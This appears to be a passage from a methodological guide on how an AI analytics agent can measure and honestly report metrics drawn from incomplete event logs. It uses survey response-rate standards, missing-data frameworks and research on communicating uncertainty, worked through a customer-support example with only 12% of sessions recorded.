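AAPOR defines six response rates, which differ in how they treat partial interviews and unknown cases, and requires researchers to name the one they used. Researchers must also explain how they estimated e, the share of unknown cases assumed to be eligible, and may not choose it to make the rate look better. These rules work equally well for event logs. "12% of the sessions the server counted" is clear because it gives the denominator, which "12% coverage" leaves out. The rules also apply to units other than people, such as workplaces, which AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) covers.

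The recorded share also depends on the metric. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006) tells federal agencies to multiply the response rate for the whole survey by the response rate for the question. If 12% of sessions have an outcome record and 75% of those records include a duration, the average duration covers 9% of sessions. Many economic surveys instead calculate the responding companies' share of a total, such as revenue. An agent adding up tokens should do the same if it can, because a few long sessions may contain most of the tokens.

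### Finding an independent count

The count of 10,000 has to come from a source that doesn't lose records for the same reasons as the outcome table. It can come from a billing system or, as in Skype's anchor method, a server log.

The best count may arrive late. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) describes how BLS handles this in its monthly survey of employers, whose sample covers about 26% of US employment. Once a year, BLS compares the survey results with unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97%. BLS first estimated that 187,000 jobs were added in July 2023. It revised that to 157,000 and then 236,000 as late survey responses arrived. Using the insurance records, it then lowered the estimate to 184,000 and finally to 148,000, a year and a half after the first estimate.

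An agent can likewise label a metric as provisional until the full count arrives. It can also use the revisions to past months to estimate roughly how wrong the newest figure might be. BLS treats its annual revision as a measure of the survey's overall error. The support company can't do this with its server log, which counts sessions but doesn't record whether they succeeded.

The agent should then calculate the share for each group, starting from the server's list of groups. In the version example, the overall share is 12%, but 27.5% of sessions on the new version have an outcome record, compared with only 1.7% on the old version.

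Medical researchers have guidance on this step in the TARMOS framework, which Lee, Tilling and colleagues (2021) set out in *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies*. They recommend a table showing how much data is missing for each variable and for the analysis as a whole. They also recommend comparing complete records with incomplete ones and looking for variables that predict which records are complete.

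In their worked example, a study of 14,684 British teenagers, 51% had no data on whether they smoked at 14, but 77% lacked at least one variable the analysis needed. An agent that joins several tables should therefore check each table and also count the events that still have all the necessary data after the last join.

### When no independent count exists

Without an independent count, the agent should report the recorded share as unknown. Survey rules don't quite cover this case, because survey researchers usually know how many people or addresses they selected. The closest guidance is AAPOR's advice on estimating e, which is to use the best evidence available, explain it, and give several estimates if methods disagree.

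The agent may be able to estimate the share roughly. Gaps in sequence numbers show some of the lost records, but usually not all. Engineers can also run 200 test sessions and count how many outcome records arrive. If 30 do, the share is about 15% for sessions like the tests. Tests on a fast office network may lose fewer records than customers' phones do.

Even without an estimate of the recorded share, the agent can report that at least 1,020 sessions succeeded and at least 180 failed, provided the table contains no duplicates. It can also report that 85% of the recorded sessions succeeded. Without a limit on the number of unrecorded sessions, the success rate across all sessions could be almost anything, so the agent can't give useful worst-case bounds for it.

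An agent can work out how large the recorded share would have to be to settle the manager's question. If every unrecorded session failed, the overall success rate would be 85% times the recorded share. The support agent would be certain to have met its 70% target only if that share were at least about 82%. An engineer who can't estimate the share may still know whether it is that high.

### Looking for losses related to the outcome

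Lee and colleagues advise researchers to start from the most plausible reasons values are missing in their study. An agent can read the app's code to find out when it sends the outcome record, check incident reports for outages, and ask engineers what happens to the record after a crash.

Related data can suggest how missing cases differ from recorded ones. In the study of teenagers, 29.3% of those with no smoking data at 14 had reported smoking by age 13, compared with 10.0% of those whose smoking at 14 was known. The teenagers with missing data were therefore probably more likely to smoke at 14. An agent could similarly check how often customers asked for a human within a day of their session. If they did so after 30% of unrecorded sessions but only 10% of recorded ones, the unrecorded sessions probably went worse.

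Missing records can bias one metric without biasing another. Lee and colleagues explain that complete records can give an unbiased estimate of a relationship if the reasons for the gaps are unrelated to the outcome, given the other variables in the analysis. In the support example, if only the app version affects which records are lost, the recorded success rates of 90% and 30% are fair estimates for the two versions. The manager can then conclude that the new version does better, even though the recorded overall rate of 85% is far too high.

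In the main analysis of the study of teenagers, which used multiple imputation, smokers scored 10.8 percentage points lower than non-smokers in their exams at 16. The difference was 7.9 points using only complete records, and 4.3 points in an extreme test that treated nearly all the teenagers with missing data as smokers. Lee and colleagues consider these results similar enough to be reasonably confident in the relationship. That seems fair for its direction, but the largest estimate of its size is more than twice the smallest.

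### Choosing what to report

Many organisations use a fixed threshold to decide when missing data need attention. The Office of Management and Budget's guidelines call for an analysis of whether nonresponse has biased the results when the response rate is below 80% for a survey or 70% for a single question. Lee and colleagues give an example of a plan that uses only complete records if fewer than 5% of cases have gaps and the gaps seem unrelated to the recorded variables. Microsoft's limit for Skype was also 5%.

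The 80% rule appears to be in force. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) lists the 2006 standards among the guidance governing US federal statistics. In June 2026, GAO found that BLS and the Census Bureau had met federal requirements for assessing the effects of low response rates. But a government web page of current policies, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, does not list the 2006 standards.

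Agencies have to follow the standards, but the 80% figure appears in a guideline, which the Office of Management and Budget describes as a recommended best practice. *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee*, from the federal committee on survey methods (FCSM), nevertheless treats the analysis as a requirement.

These rules don't cover a company's event logs, but an agent can follow the same approach. An agency can still publish when its response rate is below 80%, but the low rate prompts a study of possible bias. Such studies of several economic surveys found little evidence of bias, according to Brookings. An agent that finds a low recorded share should likewise investigate before it decides whether to report the metric.

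The bias depends on how much the recorded and unrecorded sessions differ as well as on the recorded share, so 80% has no special meaning for telemetry. If unrecorded sessions succeed 25 percentage points less often than recorded ones, the recorded rate is 5 points too high when the recorded share is 80%, and 22 points too high when it is 12%. If the target is 70%, a 5-point error hardly matters when the recorded rate is 95%, but it matters a great deal when the recorded rate is 72%, because the rate across all sessions is then below the target.

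A fixed threshold that triggers a check is better than none if nobody would check otherwise, even though critics can fairly call any such threshold arbitrary. US agencies and their contractors have produced hundreds of bias studies since 2006, with methods so varied that FCSM set up a group in 2016 to make them more comparable. A threshold is much harder to defend as proof that a metric is safe than as a reason to check it.

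A better basis for the final choice is whether the missing events could change the manager's decision:

| What the agent has found | What it can report |
|---|---|
| The worst-case bounds are all on the same side of the target | The plain figure and the recorded share |
| The company discarded records at random, with known probabilities | A weighted figure with its margin of error |
| Something recorded for every event probably explains the loss | A corrected figure, the assumption behind it and the worst-case bounds |
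| The loss probably depends on the outcome, but engineers can limit how strongly | A range based on those limits |
| Nobody can limit the loss, and the bounds include the target | The recorded counts, but no figure for all events |

An agent may need a separate rule for when to withhold a metric. *Mentorship as metadata*, a paper on data about eyelid and eye-socket surgery, examines whether medical reporting frameworks specify who decides, and when, that a data set can't support a conclusion. It proposes adding a "refusal point" for that decision. A company could set such a point in advance for each important metric, so the agent doesn't have to improvise one when a manager wants a number.

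Two smaller rules from the Office of Management and Budget apply to agents unchanged. Agencies should not use blanks or zeros to represent missing data, because people confuse them with real values, and should mark every imputed value in the file. The first rule would have prevented the false zeros in GitHub's Copilot reports.

### Two reports of the same data

Here is a misleading report on the support example:

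> The support agent solved the customer's problem in 85% of last month's sessions (95% confidence interval: 83% to 87%), well above the 70% target. This result is based on 1,200 sessions.

The arithmetic is correct, and the report gives the number of records. But it applies the 85% to all of last month's sessions and omits their total, which was 10,000. The narrow confidence interval adds to the problem by making the result look precise.

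An adequate report could read:

> The server counted 10,000 support sessions last month, but only 1,200 of them (12%) have an outcome record. The support agent solved the customer's problem in 85% of those 1,200. The recorded sessions are not typical, because 92% of them used the new version of the app, compared with 40% of all sessions. If the recorded sessions on each version are typical of that version, the success rate for all sessions was about 54%. If failures are half as likely as successes to leave a record, as our engineers believe, the rate was about 43%. With no assumption about the missing records, it could be from 10% to 98%. The support agent probably missed its 70% target, but we can't be certain from these records.

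This version gives the recorded share, the population each figure describes, the assumptions behind the corrections and the full range. It also answers the manager's question as far as the data allow. The recorded share alone would not have been enough. Similarly, AAPOR says that no single number reflects a survey's overall quality.

A dashboard has less space, but it could show "54%, estimated from 12% of sessions; possible range 10% to 98%" and link to the rest.

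### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Companies may worry that a report like this will make people distrust the agent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants to test how people react to uncertainty. In the first, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only that number. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

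The table shows the average effects across all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone:

| | Number with a range | Number with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range therefore reduced trust only a little, and less than a vague verbal warning did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which used COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. There, a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source.

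Older research is less reassuring about how people react to reported uncertainty. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one study in which about a third of people felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and another in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

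Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't realised a number was uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know. A manager should likewise trust the 85% less after learning that it covers only 12% of sessions.

The more serious worry is that readers will ignore the warning. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain a number seemed. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article each saw one of three versions of the UK unemployment rate. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the rate seem more uncertain, but by only 0.19 standard deviations, less than half the average effect in the online experiments.

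When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed either. This is a problem for telemetry, where one metric may have a range of 2 percentage points and another a range of 88. Readers might treat the two much alike unless the agent explains what the range means for their decision, as in the last sentence of the adequate report.

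These experiments don't show how managers would react to an agent's report. The texts cited official figures, and readers may respond differently when they know an AI system did the analysis. The researchers measured trust and perceived uncertainty, not decisions. They also tested uncertainty about the number itself and left for future research information about the quality of the underlying evidence, such as a recorded share.

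Some readers will miss any warning, so a company can also enforce the limit in its software. Microsoft did this when it marked Skype metrics with too much data loss as invalid. A dashboard could similarly hide any figure for all sessions that lacks a recorded share.

Too many warnings can bury the important one, and readers will soon skip a caveat that appears under every metric. Lee and colleagues put the main results of a sensitivity analysis in the article and allow the full details to go in an appendix. An agent can likewise put only the caveats that could change the decision next to the figure and move the rest to an appendix. The 8,800 missing outcomes belong next to the figure. If three out of 10,000 upload records were missing, the agent could report that in the appendix.
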